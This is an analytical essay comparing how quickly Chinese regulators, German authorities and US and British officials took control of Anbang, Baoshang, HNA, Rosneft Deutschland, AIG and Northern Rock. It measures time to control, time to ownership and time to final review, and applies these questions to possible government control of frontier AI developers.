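# How fast governments take over private companies: Chinese state takeovers and Western emergency seizures compared, with the case of frontier AI developers

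## What is being compared, and how is speed measured?

Governments sometimes take control of a private company in a crisis, usually because they fear that its collapse or its owner's conduct would harm everyone else. The trigger may be a bank run, fraud, war or sanctions. The methods range from an emergency loan on harsh terms to nationalisation, in which the state becomes the owner. Headlines are a poor test of the common view that China does this much faster than Western democracies because its officials meet fewer legal obstacles. A company "seized" in Beijing has often gone through a different process from one "nationalised" in London, and reporters count the days from different starting points.

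Most of the comparison draws on six cases. In February 2018 China's insurance regulator took over Anbang Insurance Group, an aggressive buyer of foreign assets with nearly 2 trillion yuan (about $310 billion) on its books, the state news agency Xinhua reported. In May 2019 the central bank and the banking regulator took over Baoshang Bank, a lender in Inner Mongolia, citing "serious credit risks", according to Xinhua's *China's Baoshang Bank taken over for 1 year* (2019).

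The American and British cases come from the financial crisis of 2007–2008. On 16 September 2008 the US Federal Reserve announced a loan of up to $85 billion to the insurer American International Group (AIG), on terms that would give the government a 79.9% equity interest (Federal Reserve, 2008). Northern Rock, Britain's fifth-largest mortgage lender, needed emergency support in September 2007, and the government nationalised it in February 2008, according to the National Audit Office's *The nationalisation of Northern Rock* (2009), an official audit for Parliament.

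In April 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, Germany put Gazprom Germania, a gas company, under the control of the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network regulator. In September it did the same with Rosneft Deutschland, which held about 12% of the country's oil refining capacity, according to the economy ministry (BMWK 2022). Both companies were linked to Russian state energy groups.

### Four things that people call seizure

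A state can direct a company by appointing its managers or giving them binding orders. It can also own the company by holding its shares, restrict what the company sells or to whom, or detain the founder or chief executive. "Seizure" is a loose name for all four, although any of them can happen without the others.

Rosneft Deutschland is the clearest example of a state running a company it does not own. After the German order, the Russian parent remained the legal owner of the shares but lost its voting rights, and with them its influence over management and its access to profits, according to a note by the law firm Reed Smith. In February 2026, more than three years after the order, the ministry extended the arrangement without a time limit, according to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Fiduciary management of Rosneft Deutschland GmbH and RN Refining & Marketing GmbH*.

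Chinese authorities arrested Anbang's chairman, Wu Xiaohui, in June 2017, according to the trade publication Intelligent Insurer (2018), but the regulator did not order a formal takeover of the company until eight months later.

The best recent example of restriction is the US government's order of 12 June 2026, which told the AI company Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, and the company said it would have to switch the models off for every customer to comply. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). The government kept two products off the market for those 18 days without taking a stake in the company or replacing a manager,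 so a restriction is not necessarily a mild form of control.

A rescue can also leave the state with more money at risk in a company than anyone else but little say in how it is run. The British Treasury's guarantees came to cover up to £51 billion of Northern Rock's liabilities, and Northern Rock needed the Bank of England's approval to restructure or pay dividends. Yet the Treasury took care not to become a "shadow director", a person outside the board whose instructions the directors follow, and the National Audit Office describes the Treasury's control over the company before nationalisation as limited. At AIG, the Federal Reserve's terms combined a loan, a promised equity interest and a veto over dividends. Whether such terms amount to directing a company is a matter of degree, and the date of "control" can shift by days or weeks depending on the answer.

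### Takeover, working group and trusteeship

Chinese financial law has an emergency instrument called *jieguan*, which English texts translate as "takeover". A regulator issues an order putting a team of officials in charge of a firm for a fixed period, while the firm keeps its debts and legal identity. For the Chinese cases here, "takeover" has only this meaning.

The *Law of the People's Republic of China on Commercial Banks* lets the regulator take over a bank that has suffered, or may be about to suffer, a credit crisis that could seriously harm depositors. The regulator announces a decision that gives the bank's name, the reasons, the makeup of the takeover team and the term. The team has the power to manage the bank from the day the takeover begins. The bank's debts, and the debts others owe it, don't change. The regulator can extend the term up to a total of two years. These provisions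 don't require a court order or shareholder vote beforehand, so management can change hands on the day of the announcement. The Insurance Law, in an English text from the China Insurance Regulatory Commission, follows the same pattern, but its grounds are a serious shortage of solvency, or violations of the law that harm the public interest and threaten solvency.

None of this transfers the shares. When the regulator announced the Anbang takeover, it said the company would keep operating as a private insurer while new investors came in. It approved the transfer of 98.23% of the company to an insurance rescue fund only in June 2018, as reported in Intelligent Insurer's *China takes full ownership of Anbang*.

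A *working group* is a team of officials placed inside a Chinese company to direct it, with or without a takeover order. Anbang's included people from the insurance, banking and securities regulators, the central bank and the foreign exchange administration. The Insurance Law also provides for a weaker "rectification task force", which supervises daily business while the existing managers stay in their posts. The two are distinct on paper, but an outside observer may not be able to tell them apart without knowing whether the officials or the managers have the final say, since in both cases officials sit in the company's offices and review its contracts.

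A German *trusteeship* (the ministry's English texts call it "fiduciary management") is an order that moves the owner's voting and management rights to a state agency while the owner keeps legal title. *GAZPROM Germania under state control and now?*, by the law firm Raue, reproduces the key passages of the April 2022 order. The order bars the shareholders from voting and gives their votes to the Bundesnetzagentur, which may appoint and dismiss members of the management board and give the board instructions. Dealings with the company's assets need the agency's approval. The agency therefore takes the shareholders' place and controls the company through its ordinary chain of command. The Rosneft Deutschland order took effect on the day the government published it in the Federal Gazette, and initially ran for six months.

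A Chinese takeover and a German trusteeship therefore have more in common than the countries' political systems would suggest. Both immediately give the state temporary control of a company's management without changing who owns it. Nationalisation, as at Northern Rock, transfers ownership, so the date the regulator took control of Anbang is not equivalent to the date Northern Rock was nationalised.

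### Three clocks

One number cannot describe the speed of a process that has several possible ends. The comparison uses three:

- *Time to control* is the number of days from the first public sign of crisis, or the first known state intervention, to the day officials can direct the company.
- *Time to ownership* is the number of days from that same starting point to the day the state or its nominee holds the shares.
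- *Time to final review* is the number of days from control to the last court ruling on whether the action was lawful.

The state took both control and ownership of Northern Rock on 22 February 2008, 161 days after the company announced its emergency support. At Gazprom Germania, the Bundesnetzagentur took control on 4 April 2022, but the state became full owner only that November, according to the database Global Trade Alert. Rosneft Deutschland has a short time to final review, 179 days, because the Federal Administrative Court was the first and last instance for the case and dismissed Rosneft's challenge on 14 March 2023. A complaint to the Constitutional Court remained possible in theory, but Reed Smith rated its chances as low. Where the state never acquired the shares, or no court ever ruled, the corresponding time is undefined, and entering zero would be a mistake.

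The end dates are mostly a matter of public record, but the start dates are harder to establish, and the choice of start date can greatly change the result. At Anbang, time to control was zero days if counted from the public announcement of 23 February 2018. But the regulator disclosed in the same statement that its teams had been at Anbang since June 2017, checking the books and supervising operations. Counted from their arrival, it took about eight months. If those teams could already stop a transaction, control arguably began in June 2017, and the figure drops back towards zero. *Chinese government takes over hotel investor*, a trade report from IREI, dates the regulator's letter to Anbang's management to 12 February. If that date is right, the order existed 11 days before the public heard of it.

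Western takeovers also begin out of public view. The order for Rosneft Deutschland took a day to publish, but the company had asked the ministry for help six months earlier, in March 2022, when banks and insurers were refusing to deal with it. Evidence in the court case showed that the ministry had been considering a trusteeship for some time before signs that capital was leaving the company prompted it to act. In Britain, the Treasury commissioned a team of officials to work on public ownership of Northern Rock in September 2007, before anyone had drafted a law to permit it. The search for a private buyer continued for months alongside that work.

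An order announced in a day may follow months of preparation. Timing a takeover from its announcement shows how quickly a government can act once it has a plan, a statute and a team, but it is a poor guide to how quickly the same government would react to a surprise. The starting point also has to be the same for every country. Counting the Chinese cases from the takeover order and the British one from the bank run would make China look faster because its count would start later in the process.

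### Limits of the sample

There are only six cases, and country and industry overlap almost completely. Both Chinese companies were financial firms, for which China has the special statutes described above. Both German companies were energy suppliers with Russian parents, taken over during a war. If Anbang's managers lost power faster than Northern Rock's, the cause might be China's political system, or just that China already had a takeover statute and Britain did not. A Chinese company outside finance would be a better test of whether the political system matters.

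Old timings are also unreliable because governments learn. Britain spent some of Northern Rock's 161 days creating a legal power through the Banking (Special Provisions) Act 2008, and a later British government would not have had to start from scratch. Parliament changed the framework for banks in difficulty again with the Banking Act 2009.

Failed and abandoned takeover attempts are harder to find than successful ones. In February 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct some industrial production for national defence, to compel Anthropic's cooperation in a dispute over military use of its models. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, reported that the administration had apparently dropped the idea by the end of the week. We know about this attempt because both sides were arguing in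 public. An attempt that stalls has no end date, so any average of completed takeovers leaves it out and is too short as a result. I suspect more such attempts are missing from the Chinese record than from the American one, but there is no way to count unreported attempts.

Chinese start dates have a related weakness. Caixin Global (2019), a Chinese business news service, placed the Baoshang takeover two years after the authorities "reportedly" began investigating the bank's controlling figure, Xiao Jianhua. That date relies on a press report, whereas Northern Rock had a parliamentary audit and a court heard witnesses about Rosneft Deutschland. Auditors and judges tend to uncover earlier planning, which moves the Western start dates back. Comparable Chinese planning stays hidden, which makes China look faster.

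### Why a frontier AI developer raises the same questions

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models among the most capable in the world. People usually ask whether a government would "nationalise" one, but The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that the word can hide more than it explains, and that the real issues are custody of the systems, authority over their release, access to them and the final say in decisions. Those map fairly well onto directing, owning and restricting. Washington tried or floated all three in 2026. It threatened to use the Defense Production Act. President Trump said the government might take equity stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, as *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported. In June the government issued an export order, which Brian Egan, a former government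 lawyer, discussed as an "unprecedented" measure in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Start dates matter even more here than in banking. In a rapid takeoff, when AI speeds up AI research so much that years of progress fit into weeks or months, a delay of 161 days could last longer than the emergency. A trained model is also an unusual asset. It consists of numbers, called weights, that anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run, so officials could control the company without controlling every copy.

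## How does the Chinese state take over a private company, and how long has it taken?

The Chinese state often deals with a company for a long time before a regulator issues a takeover order. This period lasted eight months at Anbang, but at Baoshang Bank about 28 months passed between the disappearance of the tycoon who controlled it and the day officials took charge. Chinese law restricted the regulators very little during those months, so the law doesn't explain the delay.

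### Before the order

A takeover usually starts as an inspection. Under article 155 of *The Insurance Law of the People's Republic of China* (2009), the regulator's staff may carry out spot checks, question anyone connected with an investigation and copy an insurer's accounts. If they find trouble, the regulator can try many measures before a takeover. It can order an insurer that is short of capital to raise more, stop selling new policies or auction bad assets, and it can limit executives' pay. It can tell an insurer that has misused its funds to change its management. Under the Banking Supervision Law, which Beijing Review (2007) printed in English, the regulator can similarly order a bank's controlling shareholders to transfer their shares, or order the bank to replace its directors.

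Among these milder steps, the insurance regulator may send in a rectification task force only after the company has missed a deadline for correcting its problems, and may force a shareholder to sell only after that shareholder has refused to correct the abuse. A takeover requires stronger grounds, but the articles on takeover don't require the regulator to give the company a chance to correct its problems first.

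Chinese authorities tend to detain the person who controls a company before they take over the company. Wu Xiaohui was arrested in the same month that the inspectors arrived at Anbang. The regulator later said it had demanded that Anbang "adjust" Wu's positions as chairman and general manager, Xinhua reported. The English translation of the Insurance Law uses the same mild verb for removing managers. Xiao Jianhua built the Tomorrow Group, the private conglomerate behind Baoshang. He had fled to Hong Kong to avoid the mainland's corruption crackdown, according to Caixin's *Cover Story* (2020). Mainland authorities took him from there in January 2017 and put him under investigation.

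Both detentions were separate from the takeover procedure. Police and prosecutors hold a founder under criminal law, while the company keeps operating under its own name. But a detention can remove most of the likely resistance to a takeover. Companies in Xiao's group held about 89% of Baoshang's shares, and with Xiao in custody it's hard to see who would have used those votes against the state. The Insurance Law also puts some pressure on managers. Once a major risk has appeared at an insurer, the regulator can ask border officials to keep the responsible managers in the country and ask the judicial authorities to freeze their property.

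### What the order does

The takeover provisions begin at article 144 of the current Insurance Law (article 145 in the 2009 text) and article 64 of the Commercial Bank Law. The 1995 text of the bank law gave the takeover power to the central bank. The State Council's banking regulator now holds that power, according to China Justice Observer's *China Laws Portal*.

Both laws let the regulator act before a company has failed. At Anbang, the regulator relied on the group's illegal practices, which it said "may seriously threaten the solvency of the company". It therefore didn't have to prove that Anbang was already short of capital, an accounting question that would have been open to argument.

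The regulator decides alone, and neither law's takeover articles provide for a hearing beforehand. Courts become involved only at the end, if at all. The insurance regulator may ask a court to restructure or liquidate an insurer that can't pay its debts. Under the *Law of the People’s Republic of China on Commercial Banks*, a court can declare a bank bankrupt only if the regulator agrees.

The newest of the orders is also the most explicit. On 3 July 2026 the National Financial Regulatory Administration (NFRA), which now supervises both banks and insurers, took over Wuhan Zhongbang Bank, an online lender that some English reports call Z-Bank. Under the notice, which Xinhua's *金融监管总局决定对众邦银行实施接管* (2026) reproduces, the shareholders' meeting, the board of directors and the supervisory board stopped performing their duties from the first day, and the takeover group assumed all their functions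 and the management of the bank. China Banking News reported that the team at Anbang likewise had full authority to exercise the rights of shareholders, directors and supervisors.

These orders go further than the wording of the bank law, whose English translation gives the team "power over the management" and doesn't mention the shareholders' meeting. The owners keep their shares but can't vote them, much as happened to Rosneft in Germany.

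The Anbang, Baoshang and Zhongbang orders all came out on a Friday, presumably to give officials a weekend before customers could queue. The Anbang and Zhongbang orders were each for one year at first, half the legal maximum. A bank takeover can end early if the bank recovers, merges with another or goes bankrupt.

### Counting the months

The table counts from the first known state intervention or, where there is no known intervention, from the first public sign of crisis.

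| Company | Starting point | Officials take charge | Time to control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anbang | June 2017: inspectors arrive, police detain Wu | 23 February 2018 | About 8 months |
| Baoshang Bank | January 2017: authorities take Xiao from Hong Kong | 24 May 2019 | About 28 months |
| Nine other Tomorrow Group institutions | January 2017: the same event | July 2020 | About 42 months |
| HNA Group | Late 2017: the group runs short of cash | February 2020 | About 26 months |
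| Zhongbang Bank | No clear date | 3 July 2026 | Unknown |

Anbang is the quickest case with a known starting point, and its takeover then lasted as long as the law permits. On 22 February 2019, as the first year ended, the regulator announced that Anbang's operation "has been stabilized" but extended the takeover for another year to "consolidate the take-over achievements" (Zhao 2019, *Insurance Giant Anbang to Remain Under Government Control for Another Year*). Under the Insurance Law, the regulator must end a takeover if the company can operate normally when the term expires. A stabilized company may not yet be able to operate normally, but the regulator decides whether it can and did not need outside agreement.

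During the second year the regulator moved healthy assets into a new company, Dajia Insurance Group, and left the toxic ones in Anbang. It also had to make sure Anbang could pay a large volume of maturing policies. By January 2020 Anbang had paid out some 1.5 trillion yuan on short- and medium-term products without a default, helped by an estimated 83 billion yuan in bank loans and 75 billion yuan from asset sales, according to Caixin's *Regulator Ends Two-Year Takeover of Fallen Anbang Insurance* (2020). The takeover ended on 22 February 2020, the last day the statute allowed.

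The two-year limit therefore had some effect on the takeover team, but it did not apply to the state's investment. A state-run insurance rescue fund controlled Dajia when the team left. At that point, the regulator planned to sell roughly 20% of Dajia to each of three companies, one private, one state-owned and one foreign. The fund would keep about a third and remain the largest shareholder.

### Why Baoshang took so long

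In an article translated in Pekingnology's *How Tomorrow Group's Baoshang Bank Failed*, Zhou Xuedong, the central bank official who led the takeover team, wrote that a special task force began looking into the Tomorrow Group's affairs in May 2017. Counting from then instead of from Xiao's disappearance shortens the interval for Baoshang to 24 months.

Zhou's account suggests that the authorities already knew enough to take over the bank at the start of those two years. The task force found that Tomorrow had taken a cumulative 150 billion yuan out of the bank since 2005 and was paying back neither principal nor interest. The interest alone came to as much as ten billion yuan a year. The bank plainly met the legal test for a takeover, yet the authorities left its management in place for two more years. According to Zhou, Tomorrow and the bank exhausted every means of raising funds and holding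 off a run during that time.

The public had little information about Baoshang's finances. The bank published no annual report for 2017 or 2018, and its excuse was that it was looking for strategic investors, according to Caixin's *Five Things to Know About the Baoshang Bank Takeover* (2019). A regulatory official told Caixin afterwards that companies in Xiao's group had repaid the bank nothing since 2017.

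Corruption is one explanation for the delay. Zhou describes senior officials at the banking regulator's Inner Mongolia branch as captured by the bank, with some taking bribes and some obtaining huge loans through companies they controlled. Investigations brought down at least six regulatory officials in the region. Corruption may explain why local supervisors missed or ignored 347 loans to 209 shell companies before 2017, but it explains less about the two years after a task force had the figures.

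The authorities seem to have hoped that someone else would pay. They had reason to fear the alternative, since Baoshang had nearly 300 billion yuan of business with more than 700 partners on the interbank market, where banks lend to one another. Before the takeover, lenders there had largely assumed that the state would stand behind any Chinese bank. On the Sunday after the order, regulators guaranteed personal deposits in full, but other debts in full only up to 50 million yuan. Borrowing costs rose sharply, and the central bank injected up to 200 billion yuan, by private estimates, to calm the market.

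The authorities had also prepared money for the rescue. On the day of the takeover, the central bank set up a company to manage a 100-billion-yuan fund for protecting depositors. Replacing the managers takes no money, but keeping a bank open the following Monday does, so the authorities may have waited partly for the fund. This is an inference from the timing, and no official has given it as the reason. Zhou also has a stake in how the delay is explained, since an official accounting for a late rescue has good reason to stress how hard the owners tried first.

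After taking charge, the state still had to decide what to do with the bank. Outside accountants and lawyers started going through its books in June 2019. They found that without public money, ordinary creditors could each have recovered only 500,000 yuan. The restructuring officially began in September, but investors wouldn't join because the shortfall was too large. The takeover team then created a new lender, Mengshang Bank, to take over the business in Inner Mongolia. It opened on 30 April 2020, 342 days after the takeover order. Huishang Bank, an existing lender, took the branches elsewhere. The state put in about 170 billion yuan, by Caixin's count.

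A court declared what remained of Baoshang bankrupt on 7 February 2021, 625 days after the order and about four years after Xiao disappeared.

### Nine companies at once, and a bank with a buyer

In July 2020 regulators took over nine more financial institutions tied to Tomorrow, all on the same day, including insurers and trust companies through which the group had raised money from the public. "They must be taken over together as they are all interconnected," a regulatory official told Caixin. Seizing them one by one would presumably have given the group time to move money between them, which officials already suspected it of doing.

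The operation shows that Chinese regulators can find enough people to take charge of nine financial firms at once. It also came roughly 42 months after authorities took Xiao, the longest wait in the table. During that time, authorities ordered the group to sell assets and recover misappropriated funds, and it sold two brokerages, two regional banks and other assets. The losses remained, and new debts kept appearing. People close to the regulators said that Tomorrow's failure to clean up its own affairs led to the seizure. At both Baoshang and these nine firms, officials treated a takeover as the last resort, although the law would have let them use it much earlier.

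Chinese authorities appear to have become faster at the later stages since then, based on the Zhongbang case. The July 2026 order named Hankou Bank on the first day as the recipient of Zhongbang's assets, liabilities, business and staff, which it will take on during the takeover. Baoshang's customers waited 11 months to find out which bank would take them on.

Size helps explain the difference. Zhongbang had assets of 123.5 billion yuan at the end of 2024 (Ma, *‘Might not be the last’*, 2026), while Baoshang had about 554 billion when officials took it over. 阿尔法工场金融家's *众邦之殇* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the case, points out that a purely online bank is also easier to hand to a single local lender. Local officials also have a larger role this time. The Hubei provincial financial bureau and the Wuhan city government lead the takeover group, and Wuhan's state-assets agency controls Hankou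 Bank.

It isn't public how long the state had been inside Zhongbang before the takeover. 阿尔法工场金融家 lists several earlier signs of trouble, though none gives a firm date from which to count. Overdue loans had risen from 749 million yuan to 2.56 billion. At least three of the bank's six founding companies were in financial difficulty, and courts had repeatedly frozen the stake of one of them. The bank had also asked to delay its annual report for "special reasons", the only one of China's 19 private banks of its type to do so. More cases may follow, as the central bank's 2025 stability report put 312 unnamed institutions in its "red zone" for high-risk lenders.

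### HNA: control without a takeover statute

The takeover articles cover banks and insurers. HNA Group, a conglomerate on the southern island of Hainan, grew out of an airline and borrowed heavily to buy hotels, property and stakes in foreign companies such as Hilton and Deutsche Bank. It had financial subsidiaries, but no regulator had statutory power to take over the whole group.

HNA announced on 29 February 2020 that the Hainan provincial government had set up a joint working group with other departments, at HNA's request, to help deal with the company's risks. The stated legal basis was HNA's consent, and the announcement cited no statute. HNA said its cash problems dated from the end of 2017 and the pandemic had made them worse. Gu Gang, who led the working group, became HNA's executive chairman, while Chen Feng, a co-founder, kept the title of chairman.

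It is unclear how freely HNA made that request, since a company that depends on state-owned banks to roll over its debts is in a weak position to refuse a provincial government's help. But because HNA had invited the officials in and appointed their leader to its own board, the province didn't have to prove grounds for stepping in and wasn't bound by a two-year limit. However, it couldn't suspend the shareholders' meeting, so on paper the owners could have changed their minds.

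The working group also couldn't cancel debts by itself. In January 2021, eleven months after the working group arrived, HNA disclosed that creditors had applied to a Hainan court to reorganise the company under bankruptcy law.

HNA is the best Chinese case for showing that officials can direct a large non-financial company without a takeover statute, but it is weaker evidence that they can do so quickly or against an owner who resists. The working group came about 26 months after HNA's first cash shortage, close to the interval at Baoshang, and by then HNA needed the help.

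A company's Communist Party committee is in place before any crisis begins, but it may not give the state a faster route to control. Baoshang had a committee, but Zhou found that it had been "virtually non-existent" for years and that its leader had become subordinate to the majority shareholder. Zhou proposed choosing Party secretaries more carefully and giving them more authority, which suggests that a committee gives the state control only if its members are more loyal to the Party than to the owner.

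### The laws now in draft

Several bills before or on their way to China's legislature would rewrite the rules for failing financial companies. The broadest, the Financial Law, would be the country's first general law for the whole sector. Regulators published it for comment in March 2026. At its first reading in June, it had 95 articles, including provisions on how to deal with failing institutions (Ma, *China's first overreaching financial law submitted for first reading*, 2026). Xinhua's *China's draft financial law seeks to strengthen protection for consumers, investors* (2026) reported that the legislature took up a revised text on 2 November.

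A separate Financial Stability Law would cover preventing and managing crises. It has been in preparation since at least 2022. After parts of its text appeared in the Financial Law, people speculated in 2026 that the government would drop it, but a legislative spokesperson said in April that both laws would go ahead in 2026, according to Caixin's *China to Advance Dual Financial Laws This Year* (2026). NPC Observer expected the legislature to review the Financial Stability Law in late June (*NPC Calendar June 2026*, 2026). At last report, neither law had passed.

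The draft Financial Law would give regulators across the financial sector the power to freeze assets and stop people leaving the country. Caixin (2026) links these tools to cases in which evidence of fraud moves faster than government agencies can coordinate. The Insurance Law already allows exit bans in a crisis, but the regulator must ask the judicial authorities to freeze a manager's property. The draft appears to let regulators issue such orders themselves. It would also extend the securities regulator's reach to the controlling shareholders and unlisted subsidiaries of listed companies, including companies outside finance.

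Critics object that the text gives regulators these powers without saying how they must use them. Caixin lists prior approvals, time limits, judicial review and a route of appeal as the missing safeguards. Wu Hong, a law professor, called for strict procedures for seizures and freezes. Trivium China's *Financial Law draft raises concerns over regulatory overreach* (2026) reports that a former central bank official was among those who warned that regulators could abuse the powers. A narrower complaint, in the law firm briefing on Conventus Law, is that a company could be fined up to 5% of its annual turnover for breaching a principle as loose as the ban on "circumventing" regulators' rules.

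Trivium's analysts think the vagueness is partly deliberate, because Beijing wants language that deters misconduct without limiting regulators in a crisis, and much of the detail will come in later rules. That may well be right, but it doesn't address the critics' worry about how regulators will use that freedom. The critics were reading the March text. Xinhua's summary of the November revision covers consumer protection, online marketing and cross-border business, and mentions no new limits on freezes or exit bans, although a summary could easily omit them.

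The Financial Stability Law is more about who gives the orders. In the 2022 consultation draft, *中华人民共和国金融稳定法（草案征求意见稿）*, a national coordinating body directs the handling of major financial risks and refers important questions to the Party leadership and the cabinet. Provincial governments handle risks in their own territory. The People's Bank of China's explanatory note, *《中华人民共和国金融稳定法（草案征求意见稿）》起草说明*, says the existing rules are scattered across many laws, are too general, and omit some important questions.

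China is also revising its banking and insurance laws. The draft revision of the Banking Supervision Law, which reached its second reading in August 2026, has a separate chapter on handling failing banks. When small banks failed in the past, the law did not clearly set out the procedure or the limits of officials' powers, according to 金融界's *20年首次大修！银监法进入二审，银行将迎哪些变化？* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site. Caixin's *In Depth* (2026) describes a series of stages in the bill, running from early warning through restructuring and takeover to bankruptcy. In September the NFRA proposed a similar overhaul of the Insurance Law, with formal procedures for winding up failed insurers, according to Caixin's *China Proposes Sweeping Insurance Law Overhaul to Tighten Shareholder Oversight* (2026).

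These bills would probably do little to speed up the takeover order, which already needs no hearing, court or vote. Any time they save would come in the months beforehand, when agencies have to agree on who acts and who pays. A formal sequence of steps could also slow regulators down if they come to feel that they must take every one. The bills would not have given Hainan a statute for taking over HNA either. The March text of the Financial Law, *中华人民共和国金融法（草案）* (2026), applies to financial activity such as deposits, loans, insurance and securities, and does not list running an airline.

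## How did Washington and London take control of AIG and Northern Rock?

Chinese regulators already had a takeover power when Anbang and Baoshang got into trouble, and they took months to use it. American and British officials had no such power over AIG or Northern Rock. Washington took control of AIG in a few days through a loan that the company could not realistically refuse. London spent five months looking for an alternative to nationalisation, then passed a law and took Northern Rock's shares within a week.

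### AIG from Friday to Tuesday

AIG's insurance subsidiaries were profitable in 2008, but the group was short of cash for two reasons. First, it had sold credit default swaps, contracts that work like insurance on bonds and loans. AIG had to hand cash to the buyers as security if the insured debt lost value or if AIG's own credit rating fell. Second, it had lent out securities in return for cash and put most of that cash into risky mortgage investments, although the borrowers could demand it back within days.

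The fullest account of what happened next is *Starr International Company, Inc. v. The United States* (2015), the US Court of Federal Claims' ruling on a shareholder's lawsuit after a 37-day trial. *Starr International Company, Inc. v. United States* (2017), from the US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, set aside the main finding against the government and endorsed only the facts that neither side seriously disputed. The times, votes and minutes in the first ruling are therefore safer to rely on than the trial judge's harsh verdict on the government's motives.

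The Federal Reserve Bank of New York, the regional arm of the US central bank that dealt with AIG, had some warning of the crisis. On 29 July AIG's chief executive, Robert Willumstad, asked the bank's president, Timothy Geithner, whether AIG could borrow from it if necessary. Geithner thought this unlikely, because AIG was an insurer, not a bank, and because the prospect of emergency loans encourages companies to take risks. The Federal Reserve began to watch AIG more closely in August but had no rescue plan ready when the crisis came.

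On Friday 12 September Willumstad told Geithner that AIG urgently needed $13–18 billion. The company's share price had fallen by almost half that week. The New York Fed urged AIG to find the money privately over the weekend, and Geithner assigned staff to study its finances.

On Saturday AIG's executives talked to possible investors and discussed with officials whether AIG's New York insurance subsidiaries could release assets to the parent company. That evening Willumstad told Geithner and the Treasury secretary, Henry Paulson, that even a private deal might need some government support. By then Geithner's staff had started to consider a loan and to assess how an AIG bankruptcy would affect other firms.

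By Sunday AIG had raised its estimate of the cash it needed to $45 billion. No private firm or sovereign wealth fund was willing to provide enough in time.

The investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy early on Monday 15 September. AIG's trading partners began to withhold payments, and its estimate of the money it needed reached $75 billion. Geithner asked JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs to assemble a group of lenders. Their bankers worked through the night on a $75 billion loan that would have given the lenders 79.9% of AIG's equity, according to the US Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition*, filed in the shareholder's Supreme Court case. The bankers gave up because AIG seemed to need tens of billions more than it was worth. By then the three main rating agencies had cut AIG's credit rating, which obliged it to make immediate payments on its swaps.

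On Tuesday AIG estimated that it needed $93 billion and expected to run out of cash the next day. The Federal Reserve Board approved a loan of up to $85 billion, on terms close to those the private bankers had drafted. Geithner phoned Willumstad that afternoon. Willumstad had two hours to get the directors' approval. One condition of the loan was that a new chief executive would replace him.

AIG's board met at about 5 p.m. Lawyers from three firms explained the alternative, bankruptcy, to the directors, and eleven of the twelve voted for the loan. Willumstad then signed a signature page with nothing attached. AIG faxed it to the New York Fed at 8:44 p.m., and the final list of terms went out seven minutes later. The Federal Reserve Board (2008) announced the loan at 9 p.m.

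Officials had spent most of those four days trying to avoid lending. After the private bankers gave up, the officials went from a draft to a signed acceptance in less than a day.

### A power to lend

In 2008, Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act, then about 75 years old, let the Board of Governors authorise a regional Reserve Bank to lend to any individual, partnership or corporation in "unusual and exigent circumstances". The borrower had to provide security that satisfied the Reserve Bank and be unable to get adequate credit elsewhere. The failed search for private money showed that AIG met the second condition.

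The section gave the Federal Reserve no power to dismiss a chief executive or acquire a company's shares. The US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit noted in 2017 that the AIG loan was the largest the Federal Reserve had ever made under the section, and the only one for which the government received equity.

The US Department of Justice gives three reasons for asking for the shares: taxpayers deserved a reward for the risk, the shareholders would otherwise have enjoyed a windfall, and a loan on softer terms than the private bankers had proposed would have encouraged other troubled firms to come to the Federal Reserve first. The trial judge found the terms punitive and thought that section 13(3) did not authorise the equity stake. The appeals court decided the case on other grounds, so the question of whether the stake was authorised remains open. Officials kept the stake just below 80%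 because at 80% the New York Fed would probably have had to put AIG's assets and debts on its own books.

Legally, the AIG rescue was a contract. The US Department of Justice points out that neither the New York Fed nor the Board of Governors could force AIG to accept, and that both had considered that it might refuse. Geithner testified that if AIG had refused, the government would have offered no further help and AIG would presumably have filed for bankruptcy. The New York Fed's lawyer had called the offer "take it or leave it", however, and the judge in the US Court of Federal Claims concluded that AIG was at the government's mercy.

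Both descriptions are accurate, because AIG was legally free to refuse but had no tolerable alternative. But the government had not created the threat of bankruptcy, and could not have created it at will. AIG's directors agreed because they expected the company to run out of cash the next day. A company with enough cash could have declined the same terms.

AIG's shareholders never voted on the rescue. New York Stock Exchange rules normally require a shareholder vote before a company issues rights to 20% or more of its voting power, but they allow an exception if the delay would seriously endanger the company's finances and the board's audit committee approves. AIG's audit committee invoked the exception on the evening of 16 September.

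### Control in days, shares in months

Paulson had less than a day to find a new chief executive for AIG. Within three hours, a Treasury colleague picked Edward Liddy, the retired head of the insurer Allstate, and Paulson offered him the job by phone. On the morning of Wednesday 17 September, Liddy met AIG's senior managers alongside Sarah Dahlgren, the New York Fed official whom Geithner had put in charge of the company. Dahlgren later testified that Liddy was clearly in charge at that meeting. AIG's board formally appointed him the next day.

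Dahlgren's team grew to several hundred people, including about a hundred from the investment bank Morgan Stanley and a similar number from the accountants Ernst & Young. AIG had to pay for these advisers. The team was effectively a working group like the one at Anbang, but its authority came from a loan rather than a regulator's order.

Five days after Willumstad's Friday phone call, officials could direct AIG, but they did not yet own any of it or have a binding promise of shares. All the drafts circulating on 16 September carried a notice that they were not legally binding. The trial judge found that no binding agreement on equity existed until 22 September, and the US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit did not overturn that finding.

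The New York Fed's loans to AIG gave it leverage before the final agreement. It had advanced $14 billion after the vote on 16 September and more over the following days, all repayable on demand and no later than 23 September. If AIG had rejected the final agreement, it would have had to repay all of that money at once.

The terms changed in the government's favour during those days. The Board of Governors had approved warrants (options to buy shares), which would have carried no votes until the government exercised them at a cost of roughly $30 billion. The final list of terms on the 16th described the equity as "form to be determined". On 21 September the New York Fed's lawyers proposed preferred shares that would carry 79.9% of the votes as soon as AIG issued them. AIG's managers had expected warrants, but its board accepted the same evening. One of the New York Fed's lawyers had written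 on 17 September that "avoiding a SH [shareholder] vote we don't control is a primary goal".

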